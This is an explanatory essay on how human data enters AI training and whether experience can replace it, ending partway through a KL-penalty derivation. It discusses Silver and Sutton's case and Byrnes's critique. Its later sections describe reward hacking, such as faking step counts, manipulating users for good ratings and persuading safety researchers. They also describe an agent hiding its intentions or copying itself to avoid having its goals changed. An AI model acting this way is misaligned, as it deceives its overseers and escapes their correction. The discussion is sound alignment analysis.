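# Human data as a foundation for advanced AI reasoning, and the alternatives to it

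## Where human data enters an AI system, and what could replace it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one short piece at a time, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A model acquires grammar and arithmetic through training rather than explicit programming. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model's output becomes useful. It relies mostly on human-derived data, which is anything people supply to training, including text, worked examples, ratings, lists of tasks and the rules for scoring them. The main alternative is experience, meaning data that a system produces by acting in an environment and observing the results. AI researchers disagree about how far experience can replace human data, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing where human data is used in training.

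Human data enters an AI system at several stages, in a different form each time. A single algebra problem, solving 3x + 7 = 22 to get x = 5, is enough to illustrate them.

### The stages of training, on one equation

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer collects an enormous body of text and splits it into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. In a textbook, the line after "3x + 7 = 22" is very often "3x = 15", and a model trained on enough such pages learns the pattern.

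Many developers don't publish their training text, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the text behind its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources of 5.93 trillion tokens. About 76% came from web pages, 14% from academic documents and 7% from computer code on GitHub. Mathematical web pages and scientific papers made up most of the rest, and Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks made up only 0.04%. For the equation, then, people wrote every textbook chapter, lecture note and forum reply containing a solution to a similar one, and few of them were writing for a machine.

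Pretraining produces a base model, which can often solve an equation but does not reliably answer when asked. Given "Solve 3x + 7 = 22", it may continue with "Solve 5x − 2 = 13", because exercise sheets list one problem after another. The guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model treats an instruction as more text to continue. Some developers then add a shorter stage, often called midtraining. The Olmo team used about 100 billion tokens for this stage, with a heavy share of mathematics and code. Part of the mathematics consisted of web pages that another model, Qwen3, had rewritten.

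The later stages are together called post-training. The first is usually supervised fine-tuning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as further training of an already trained model on specific datasets to improve it in the domain they cover. For a reasoning task, the dataset consists of worked examples. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes each example as a triple (x, c\*, y\*), where x is the question, c\* the working and y\* the answer. For instance, x could be "Solve 3x + 7 = 22", c\* "subtract 7 from both sides to get 3x = 15, then divide by 3", and y\* 5. The model learns to imitate the examples because training minimises the average of −log π(c\*, y\* | x), where π(c\*, y\* | x) is the probability the model gives to that working and answer, given the question. Intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it answers is called its chain of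 thought.

AI models now write some of the worked examples that people used to write. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors wrote the desired answers, and for the first models they also had to write the requests, because users of the older GPT-3 seldom phrased anything as an instruction. The fine-tuning set had about 13,000 prompts. The set for Olmo 3's reasoning model has more than two million, and other AI models wrote the long workings, though many of the questions still come from people.

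Human feedback is people's ratings or comparisons of a model's outputs, used as a training signal. Giving it takes less work than writing an answer. Suppose the model gives two replies to the equation, both ending in 5, one with the steps laid out and one with only the number. A rater marks which is better. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings and scores outputs in the raters' place. The developer then applies reinforcement learning (RL), training by trial and error in which behaviour that earns a higher score becomes more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and another 31,000 for RL. The second set had no human labels because the reward model scored the outputs.

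In RL with verifiable rewards, a program checks the result and assigns the score. The program may be a proof checker or a unit test, which runs a piece of code and compares its output with the expected one. The check for the equation is simpler. The checker in Ettinger and colleagues tidies up the model's final answer, compares it with a reference answer using algebra software, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, the example is now a pair, (x, y\*), instead of a triple, and training maximises the average reward r(y, y\*), where y is the model's answer. People still supply the question, the answer key and the checking program, but no longer the working.

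A score of just 1 or 0 can change how a model reasons. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the equation and two reach the correct answer, 5, so the average score is 0.25. The Olmo method subtracts that average from each attempt's score to get its "advantage", which is +0.75 for each correct attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts, including every step of the working, more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. If all eight attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so the Olmo team leaves such groups out.

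The attempts differ because a model picks its tokens partly at random. Researchers therefore often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. A model that solves the equation in one attempt out of four has a pass@1 of 25%. If the attempts are independent, its pass@4 is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%.

A checker scores only what its author thought to check. If it gave full marks to any reply containing the number 5, a model could earn a perfect score by writing out every number from 1 to 100. Earning a high score in a way the designers did not want is called reward hacking, and it can happen with a reward model as well as a program.

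According to *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on post-training, fine-tuning teaches form, training on preferences teaches taste, and verifiable rewards teach judgement, with a program checking the results. Not every developer uses all the stages. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes putting the larger model, Super, through all of them and then having it learn from several specialised "teacher" models, while the smaller Lightning gets only fine-tuning and verifiable rewards. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes leaving out human feedback because a program could check every task in the RL set and a reward model would have added noise. Such task sets can be large. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on an earlier NVIDIA model, lists 37 datasets across 21 training environments, including competition mathematics, code, resistance to misuse and work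 at a computer terminal.

The human prior is the set of habits, concepts and values a model acquires from human text before RL begins. For example, a model that subtracts 7 from both sides of an equation on its first scored attempt learned that move from textbooks rather than by trial and error.

### Four things human data can provide

For the equation, people contribute four kinds of things. They supply knowledge, such as the fact that 3x means three times x. They also supply methods of reasoning, such as undoing the addition before the multiplication and putting the result back into the equation to check it. Human data can also provide goals, because the equation alone doesn't determine whether the user wants a solution or a new exercise, or whether they want just a number or an explanation that a twelve-year-old can follow. Finally, people provide checks on the result, in the form of an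 answer key, a program that applies it, or a rater's opinion.

Human data serves more than one purpose at each stage. Pretraining text contains knowledge and methods, along with a good deal about what people want and approve of. A worked example shows a method, and its tone and layout also show a goal. Each rating is a check on one answer, and together the ratings show what the raters value.

Developers can also replace one kind of human data while still relying on another. A developer who replaces worked solutions with an answer key no longer supplies new methods but still supplies a way to check answers. For open-ended conversation, which has no answer key, Ettinger and colleagues have a language model score each reply between 0 and 1. The model does the checking, but its designers still express what they want through its written instructions. Whether AI can do without human data may therefore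 have a different answer for knowledge than for goals, so the following sections discuss each kind separately.

### The alternatives, and what is still human in them

Self-play is training in which a system generates its own opponents or tasks. For example, two copies of a chess program play each other, and both learn from the result. People supply the rules of chess, including what counts as winning, but no example games.

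Verifiable rewards replace the human rater, and often the human worked solution too. Somebody still has to write the checker, and usually the tasks.

A simulator is a program that imitates part of the world, such as the movement of a robot arm or the strength of a new material. An AI system can easily act in it millions of times and observe what happens. People build the simulator and decide which outcome counts as success.

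Sensor and video data come from instruments. In *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton defines experience as "the sensations and actions of an agent's ordinary interaction with the world", and contrasts it with the special training data that supervised learning needs. By that definition, a robot's own camera feed is experience, but a library of recorded video is not, or not fully, because the model that learns from it took none of the actions and people chose what to film.

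Artificial sequences are strings that a simple rule produces, such as nested brackets or the successive states of a grid of cells. They have no subject matter. A model can train to predict them before it trains on human text, or in place of some of that text. The only human contribution to these sequences is the choice of rule.

Model-generated data, also called synthetic data, is training data that an AI model has written. For one Olmo 3 dataset, a model wrote 100 new problems similar to each of 7,500 problems in a published mathematics collection. The new problems still depend on the original ones and on the human text that the model learned from.

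Provenance matters for data of this kind. It is the record of where the data came from, who made it, when, and on what terms others may use it. For a worked solution to the equation, the record would show whether a teacher, a student on a forum or a model wrote it, in what year and under what licence. Developers can keep such records for machine-written text too. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA used a model to translate English documents into a dozen widely used South Asian languages, and kept a note of the source for every translation that passed the quality check.

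Training "without human data" is therefore a matter of degree, and projects differ in which part they remove. The *Rufus-Air* (2026) recipe includes a human-feedback stage but collects no new human ratings. A ready-made reward model scores every answer, and the developers take only the prompts from an older set of human comparisons. Any human judgement left in the scores comes from that reward model.

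Zhao and colleagues go much further, with a system that invents its own programming problems and solves them. The "zero data" in their paper's title means that the RL stage uses no collection of questions and answers put together by people. People still supplied other parts of the system. It starts from a pretrained base model, and its designers fixed three types of task and wrote the prompts that ask for them. They also gave it a Python interpreter, the standard program for running Python code, to test whether each problem is valid and each answer correct. Finally, they supplied one seed program, which returns its input unchanged, though they note that the system could have started without one.

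Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues that future AI systems will learn predominantly from experience, but a footnote adds that experience and human data are not exact opposites, because a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of what it experiences. The paper gives the example of a cake recipe proposed by an AI system. If an expert reads the recipe and judges it before anyone bakes the cake, the score is a human prejudgement. If someone bakes the cake, eats it and reports that it tasted good, the paper counts the report as a reward grounded in the environment, though it too comes from a person.

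## The argument that human data limits reasoning

The best-known case for moving beyond human data comes from two researchers who built their careers on reinforcement learning. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and Richard Sutton has received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton accept that imitating people has taught language models a great range of skills to a competent level. They doubt that imitation on its own can take a system past human ability in mathematics, coding or science. Their argument has five premises:

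1. Useful human data is running out. Developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the high-quality sources that can still improve a strong system.
2. New discoveries are not in the data. A record of what people know cannot contain a theorem that nobody has proved or a technology that nobody has invented.
3. Human raters cannot reward ideas they undervalue. If an expert scores a proposal before anyone tries it, a good idea that looks bad gets a low score, and training steers the system away from it.
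4. Models inherit the errors of their age. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by the spirits in things. One trained on the thought of 1,000 years ago might have appealed to God, and one from 300 years ago to Newton's mechanics.
5. Human language is unlikely to be the best medium of thought. More efficient ones probably exist, and a system that learns from experience could find them.

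Silver and Sutton conclude that further progress requires data from experience, because such data improves as the system gets stronger. They expect any fixed method of producing synthetic data to fall behind the system.

The premises differ in how much they would prove if true. A shortage of text would slow progress, but more text would not help a system reach an idea that no training signal can reward. The claim about language concerns efficiency, since a system with enough time can reach a right answer even in an inefficient medium.

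### Sutton's earlier essay

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a forerunner of this argument, describes a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps in the short term and satisfies them. In the long run progress levels off, and the breakthrough eventually comes from a rival approach that puts more computation into search and learning. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat entries that drew on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

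Language models only partly fit this history. They follow Sutton's advice in that they use a general learning method and enormous amounts of computation, and nobody writes the rules of grammar into them. But they learn from what people have already found out, and Sutton wanted agents that can "discover like we can" instead of agents that contain our discoveries. In the 2025 paper, human data has the role that hand-written knowledge had in the 2019 essay. Models that learn from text have kept improving with more computation and more data, though, and extra computation doesn't improve hand-written rules.

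Sutton's examples also keep some human design. He notes that modern vision systems still use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. People chose that structure because an object stays the same object when it moves. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied about a week later in *A Better Lesson*, linking the essay to a preference, common among newcomers to the field, for adding computing power over designing a specialised structure.

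### Three research programmes

Sutton presented the newer paper to a wide audience in a talk at a conference in Edmonton. The institute that runs the conference published the talk as *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). He and Silver have since pursued the idea separately. Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence, which attracted investors in 2026 and aims to build systems that acquire their knowledge through reinforcement learning. Silver's best-known earlier systems learned inside games and proof checkers, where a computer can generate experience quickly and score it exactly.

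Sutton's Oak Lab starts from the "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is vastly larger and more complex than any agent in it. If so, an agent can never store a complete model of the world and has to keep learning for as long as it operates. The lab also rejects synthetic data because, on this view, any program that generates the data is tiny compared with the world it is supposed to represent.

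Yann LeCun, for many years the chief AI scientist at Meta, shares the doubts about text. He wants systems to learn world models, which predict how a situation will develop and what an action would change. He expects them to learn much of this by watching video, and he has long argued that trial and error should play only a small part. Recorded video does not count as experience by Sutton's definition, so the three disagree about whether a system must act to learn.

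### Predicting a text can take more skill than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in a 2023 post called *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a model trained to predict human writing can become more capable than the writers. Suppose a web page lists the product of two large prime numbers and then the primes. The person who made the page picked the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first, so to predict the primes it would have to factor the product, and nobody knows a practical way to do that when the primes are large enough.

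*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a simpler example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A murder mystery reveals the criminal's name near the end. To predict the name, a model has to work out from the evidence who did it. The novelist may have chosen the murderer first and planted the clues afterwards, without having to solve the case.

Finzi and colleagues tested whether a model learns the extra skill. They began with a table that gives, for each of eight symbols, the probability of every symbol that could follow it. A short program used the table to produce a sequence of 512 symbols. The researchers then hid part of the table and trained a model to predict the sequence from what remained. The program only looked up probabilities, but the model also had to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence so far. It learned to use the visible entries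 first and to estimate the hidden ones later, and its final error matched the theoretical value for a predictor that does both.

A second experiment showed how much computation such inference can require. The model had to predict the result of a scrambling rule after the researchers hid some of the starting digits, each a 0 or a 1. The computation it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden digits, as one would expect if it were trying every possible combination. Predicting a text can therefore require a skill that no feasible amount of training will produce, as with Yudkowsky's primes.

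These results undermine the idea that the writer's ability sets a ceiling for the model. They are weaker evidence against the premise about new discoveries. Training rewards the model for naming the murderer because the book eventually gives the name. An unproved theorem has no proof in the training data, so a model could prove it only by applying skills it learned from solved cases.

Some of this transfer does happen. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written in two orders, with the final board position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first is harder because the model has to work out the moves from it. Models trained on this order later did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and significantly better at judging which side had the advantage. Both follow-up tasks were still chess, however, and the researchers warn that learning more structure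 does not guarantee better results on any particular new task.

### Beating the people one imitates

A model can also outperform the people in its data by averaging out their mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with chess. They took about one billion games from Lichess, a free chess website, and trained models only on games between players below a certain rating. Each model learned to predict the text of the game record without seeing the board, the players' ratings or a statement of the rules. The models then played Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings, and lost any game in which they failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

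The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but only at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's moves are. At temperature 1, the model picks moves in proportion to its learned probabilities, while near temperature 0 it almost always picks the move with the highest probability.

Suppose players find the best move in a chess position 60% of the time and spread their other choices over several different blunders. A model that copies those proportions also finds the best move 60% of the time, while one that always takes the most common move finds it every time. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that if all the experts answer the same mix of questions, a perfect imitator learns the average of their behaviour and its average score equals the average of theirs, so it can't beat the best of them. Sampling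 at low temperature favours the most probable answers, which works something like a majority vote. It lets the model surpass every expert exactly when always choosing the most probable answer would.

Majority votes help because independent mistakes rarely coincide. If three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If the judges all make mistakes on the same questions, the majority is no more accurate than one judge. If their mistakes are independent but each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is less accurate than one judge, at 35.2%.

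The chess results show the same dependence on varied mistakes. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues found that moves in common positions varied less in this dataset than in the two from weaker players. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random errors. Better players share more of their weaknesses, so a vote among them removes fewer mistakes.

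The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. This fits a weak player who plays reasonably until one serious blunder. Zhang and colleagues say they found a way to remove errors and have no evidence of new abstract reasoning. Their result refutes the claim that imitation can never exceed the best person imitated. But lowering the temperature doesn't correct a belief that nearly everyone in the data shares, and Silver and Sutton's history of physics is about such beliefs.

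### Whether computation can create knowledge

The data processing inequality seems to rule out a system reaching a discovery that its human data doesn't contain just by thinking harder about that data. The theorem concerns a fact of interest W, data X that carries information about W, and anything Y computed from X alone. It states that I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W), where I is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. For instance, sharpening a blurred photograph can't add detail about the scene that the camera didn't record. By the same reasoning, a model that trains on text and then writes more text can't add information about the world to what it has read.

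AlphaZero, a program that learned chess purely by self-play, appears to contradict the theorem. The rules of chess fit on a page and the learning algorithm is short, yet the trained program contains megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. Finzi and colleagues accept the theorem but attribute the problem to its assumption that whoever receives the data has unlimited computing power. Such a recipient could work out the best move in every position from the rules alone, so the move would add no information. A real player or program has limited computing power, so the result of the calculation is new information.

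They therefore define a measure that depends on the learner's computing budget. Among all the programs P that can run within a time limit T, take the one that gives the shortest total description of the data X:

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

Data can be described by a program that predicts it, plus the bits still needed to specify the data once the program has made its predictions. The length of the best program in bits is the data's "epiplexity", and the average number of bits still needed is its time-bounded entropy. A series of coin flips has almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program that assigns equal odds does as well as any other, so nearly all of the description is entropy. An endless alternation of 0 and 1 has little epiplexity and little entropy. English prose has more epiplexity than either, because predicting it well takes a large program that captures grammar, facts and plots.

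Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each either on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours, and only 256 such rules exist. The researchers applied a rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With rule 15, the models quickly learned a simple repeating pattern that left little else to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress because they could not distinguish the output from random noise. With rule 54, they kept improving throughout training and learned a large amount of structure. The three rules take the same amount of computation to run and are almost equally short, so running a computation can create something worth learning, though it often creates only noise or repetition.

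Nottingham, a blogger who describes herself as untrained in the field, objects that in earlier attempts to get round the theorem, information enters unnoticed through the choice of what to compute. A computer that tries every key on an encrypted message, for example, needs outside knowledge of the language to recognise the right result among the gibberish. Her point is good for decryption but explains little about the automata. Choosing one rule out of 256 takes only eight bits, and describing how to apply it takes a short program, but the models learned far more than that from rule 54.

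Finzi and colleagues' answer applies to discoveries that can be calculated from what is already known. The rules of chess and the axioms of mathematics determine their consequences, so a system can in principle discover new ones by calculation. The side effects of a new drug may also follow from the laws of physics, but no one could carry out the calculation, so in practice someone has to run a trial. The premise that new discoveries are not in human data is therefore strongest in the experimental sciences, whereas in mathematics existing knowledge plus enough computation might be sufficient.

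The same work bears on the worry that text is running out. Finzi and colleagues estimate that a learner with more computing power extracts more structure from the same text, up to a limit. For a dataset of D tokens, the limit is proportional to D^(1−β), where β describes how quickly a model's errors fall as it gets more data. If β is 0.3, doubling the text raises the limit by about 62%. More computation can therefore delay the need for new data but does not remove it.

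They also estimate that text holds more learnable structure per token than images or video do. In one collection of small images, over 99% of the information was unpredictable detail about individual pixels. This is some evidence against LeCun's hopes for video. However, grouping pixels into larger units considerably raised the estimate of learnable structure in images, and LeCun wants models to predict abstract features of a scene instead of pixels.

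### The limits of the checker

A system that generates its own data still needs a way to tell good results from bad. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) argues that the data processing inequality is too pessimistic on its own, because successful methods bring in a signal from outside the model. The signal may come from a checking program, a scoring guide, an environment or another model. Improvement can continue as long as the signal carries relevant information that the model lacks.

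*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reports an experiment in which a system had to recover the hidden rule behind a set of data over repeated rounds of training. When the system trained only on its own conclusions, they stayed consistent with one another, but its accuracy on outside tests hardly moved and ended at about 54%. With an independent check in each round, accuracy reached 99%, and it reached 100% when the system also chose which cases to have checked. The task was artificial and had an exact right answer, so the figures don't carry over to open-ended work.

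*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyzes mathematically what happens when a model retrains repeatedly on its own output after a checker has filtered it. The model improves at first, because the filter removes noise, but in the long run it converges on what the checker knows, and a biased checker leads it away from the truth. The proof covers simple statistical models, and experiments with language models match it only broadly. Still, it makes Silver and Sutton's point about human raters precise. If raters are the only outside signal, the model ends up with their opinions, including the mistaken ones.

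The best reply is that judging an answer is often easier than inventing one. A weak chess player who would never find a checkmate in five moves can follow it once someone plays it out, and anyone with a calculator can confirm that two primes multiply to the right product. People can therefore reward many answers they couldn't have produced. This works when a result can be checked immediately, but works badly for a research proposal or a piece of medical advice, whose merits show only later. For such cases, Silver and Sutton propose rewards based on measured outcomes, though someone must then choose what to measure.

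### Inherited errors and inherited knowledge

Silver and Sutton describe how people moved from animism to modern physics through contact with reality, by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. They argue that a system without such contact would become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge. Taking a majority vote or an average over a period's writings cannot remove an error that all its writers shared, which supports their argument.

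The history also shows how much reasoners gain from other people's records. Kepler derived the laws of planetary motion from Tycho Brahe's observations, and Newton built on Kepler's work. Someone had to make the observations, but it didn't have to be the person who drew conclusions from them. The written record contains measurements as well as theories, and measurements can remain useful after the beliefs of the people who made them have been rejected. A model that reads new experimental results learns from the world secondhand, much as a theoretical physicist does.

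People's reasoning depends heavily on what they inherit from others. The equation from the previous section, 3x + 7 = 22, is easy for a schoolchild because mathematicians worked out the notation over centuries, and the practice of using letters for unknown numbers is only about 400 years old. Few children would invent this notation from experience alone. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. On this account, learning from human data is a way of joining a process that has always advanced human thought.

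Gopnik also separates imitation from innovation, so the culture reply doesn't settle the matter in favour of human data. In a 2023 article with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, she describes a test in which people and language models had to draw a circle without a compass. They could choose a ruler, which people associate with compasses, or a teapot, which has a round base to trace. Children and adults chose the teapot more reliably than the models did. Those models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, but the distinction is still useful. Gopnik and her colleagues think cultural transmission is indispensable but not enough for discovering something new, and they agree with Silver and Sutton on the second point.

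Silver and Sutton object to relying on human data "in isolation". Their leading example, the theorem-proving system AlphaProof, began with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million of its own. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how long human knowledge keeps helping and whether it eventually gets in the way.

### Language as a medium of thought

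Silver and Sutton accept that a language model can in principle carry out any algorithm, given enough room to write tokens and read them back. But they argue that a system built on human language is very unlikely to be the most efficient of all the systems that can do this. They mention symbolic and continuous forms of computation as alternatives, and note that AlphaProof proves theorems in a way quite unlike a human mathematician's.

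Finzi and colleagues found that a model with enough computing power abruptly began to predict the final row of a cellular automaton much better when it could write out the intermediate rows first. It had probably found the simple underlying rule. A model that had to jump straight to the final row needed a much more complicated set of approximations. Writing out the steps helped even though they contained no words, which suggests that much of the value of a chain of thought may come from working in stages, whatever the notation.

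Even if a better medium exists, a system that reasons in human language may still reach an answer, only with more computation, and *The Bitter Lesson* itself relies on computation becoming steadily cheaper. People can also read human language, an advantage that a measure of efficiency leaves out. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make future systems harder to interpret.

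## The argument that values have to come from human data

The case for moving beyond human data is mostly about knowledge and reasoning. A system that learns by trial and error also needs a goal, which it gets from its reward. Language models get much of their reward from people's ratings and from tasks that people wrote. Silver and Sutton therefore ask themselves, "Where do rewards come from, if not from human data?"

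Silver and Sutton begin their answer by naming more than twenty quantities that an agent connected to the world could measure, including cost, hunger, exam results, profit and energy use. They also cite an argument they made with two colleagues in 2021, that maximising even one such signal might produce general intelligence, because reaching a simple goal in a complicated world takes many different skills. But an agent that maximised a single signal would not do whatever its users asked, so Silver and Sutton sketch a way of choosing among the signals.

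### A reward with two levels

Suppose a user asks a health assistant to "improve my fitness". At the lower level of the scheme, a neural network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs one number, the reward, which might depend here on the user's heart rate, sleep duration and daily steps. The agent learns by trial and error which suggestions increase the reward. At the upper level, the user reports how satisfied they are, and training uses those reports to adjust the network.

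For example, the reward function might start by giving most weight to steps. The agent discovers that suggesting a walk at eleven at night adds steps, although the user then sleeps less. After two weeks the user reports feeling worse. The upper level shifts some of the weight from steps to sleep, so late walks no longer increase the reward, and the agent learns to suggest earlier ones. It has learned this from one complaint and thousands of sensor measurements. Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of autonomous learning. Their proposal keeps people as the source of the agent's goals but greatly reduces how much feedback they have to give.

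They claim it has some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can adjust when hardware fails or a pandemic changes how people live, and it can notice when its behaviour is upsetting someone and change it. Developers can also correct a bad reward gradually. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI system with the goal of making paperclips uses up the whole Earth. Under the two-level scheme, signs of human concern would change the reward long before that. Physical experience also takes time, as in trials of a new drug, and this may slow down an AI system that is improving itself.

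Silver and Sutton concede that learning from experience will increase certain risks. Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to intervene, so people need more reason to trust them in advance. The agents may also displace workers. People revise the goals they set for one another when somebody exploits them, but Silver and Sutton accept that such revision doesn't guarantee perfect alignment between what a system pursues and what people intended.

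### Knowing what people want and caring about it

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful future systems will be RL agents, and he works full-time on giving such agents safe goals. He argues that the two-level scheme would produce an agent indifferent to whether people live or die.

Byrnes starts from the difference between facts and motives. If Ahmed joins a queue and gets ice cream, an onlooker learns what Ahmed wanted and how to get ice cream. This gives the onlooker no reason to join the queue unless they already like ice cream. Understanding another mind doesn't make someone care about it either, since hunters think about what an animal wants so that they can kill it. Most people do pick up motives from those around them, but Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, such as the wish to fit in with people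 they admire. An RL agent has only the drives that its reward function gives it, and nobody knows how to write human drives as a reward function.

Language models acquire human behaviour more directly. During pretraining, the adjustment that makes a model predict the letter "a" in some context also makes it write "a" there. A model that learns to predict a polite reply therefore learns to give one, and it needs no goal of imitating people to do so. This doesn't happen in an agent whose predictions and actions are separate. For example, a robot can learn to predict a nurse's movements precisely without changing how it moves its own arms.

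Byrnes therefore treats a language model's apparent kindness as some evidence that it really is kind, because the model inherits its tendencies from people, most of whom are not callous. He makes exceptions for unusual prompts and for models with a lot of RL after pretraining. He would not treat apparent kindness in a pure RL agent as such evidence, because the agent benefits from cooperating as long as people can switch it off.

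Byrnes then considers correcting rewards by trial and error. Developers train an agent, watch what it does, and change the reward or the environment if they dislike the result. He accepts that this works well today and will for some time, but it fails once an agent can plan around it. Someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, and an agent that expects its programmers to change its goals can likewise prepare by hiding its intentions or copying itself elsewhere. Updating the reward after it has done so is too late.

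The argument implies several kinds of reward hacking in the fitness example. The agent could force the user to exercise, or attach the step counter to a paint shaker. If the user's satisfaction is added to the reward, the agent has a reason to pressure or manipulate the user into giving good reports. Byrnes, who is not entirely sure he has understood the two-level scheme, reads it as choosing weights for perhaps a hundred measured signals. If every combination of weights rewards something dangerous when an agent pursues the reward hard enough, choosing the weights flexibly doesn't help.

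One remedy would be to reward the agent only for short-term results, such as the user's fitness an hour later. That would reduce the benefit of seizing control, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes thinks, with regret, that long-term goals are probably necessary for general intelligence.

### What Byrnes assumes, and what his readers objected

The argument about facts and motives requires no forecast, but the prediction of a callous agent depends on assumptions about future systems. Byrnes states several of them in his replies to comments. He assumes that all or nearly all of the agent's behaviour comes from RL, that the agent learns continuously, and that it can plan over long periods in the real world when rewards are rare. He does not claim that the language models of 2025 fit this description.

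A system that starts from a pretrained model and then learns a great deal by RL would fall between his two cases. Silver and Sutton's own example, AlphaProof, started from human proofs. The outcome for such a hybrid depends on how much of the human prior remains after RL, and that has to be tested.

One commenter doubts that developers could build a very capable agent without first solving reward hacking. AlphaZero learned from games, where a win is hard to fake. A research agent might earn its reward with papers that look convincing but don't work, and further training would then improve its ability to impress instead of its research. To improve the agent's research, developers would have to learn how to specify goals precisely, and they could use the same knowledge for safety.

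Byrnes replies that people could withhold the reward until they were sure of the result. If the task were to make money, they could wait until the money had been in the bank for some time. The developer could profit from this arrangement until the agent became able to seize the reward for itself. The commenter objects that keeping people in the process would remove most of the value of automation, but checking a bank balance takes little work. However, the balance doesn't show how the agent made the money, so a reward can make an agent capable without making it behave well. Byrnes thinks the method would fail for AI safety research. Experts in that field disagree about which arguments are sound, so an agent could earn its reward by persuading them.

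Another commenter suggests that RL might give an agent a collection of attractions and aversions, as upbringing seems to do for humans, rather than a deliberate pursuit of reward. Byrnes answers that the agent could be callous in either case. He adds that continuous learning would keep updating the agent's habits as it met new situations.

The same commenter later goes further, arguing that evolution and culture have done most of the learning behind human behaviour and that each person adds only a little. The commenter also argues that an agent that learned by RL alone would come to care about its reward and not about the world, so real concern for the world has to come from its built-in makeup or from imitation. Byrnes disagrees that imitation is a separate source, because he thinks people imitate others when their innate drives make it feel worthwhile. He also points out that many people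 avoid addictive drugs even though they know the drugs would feel good, so a learner doesn't inevitably chase its own reward signal.

Byrnes also takes the existence of kind and capable people as a reason to think that a suitable reward function exists. If somebody found it, an agent could come to care about people without imitating any human text, so his argument doesn't show that values must come from human data. It does show that observing the world doesn't supply them, and that developers who give up imitation need another source, which nobody has yet found.

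### Staying close to a human-like model

Developers can combine the two approaches by starting from a model of human text, training it by RL, and penalising it for moving too far from where it started. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀ is the original model and π the new one, the KL divergence from π₀ is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the outputs y that the new model produces. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it becomes large when the new model often does things that the original would hardly ever do. Training then maximises

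E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E[R(y)] is the expected reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. Setting the derivative to zero, with the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

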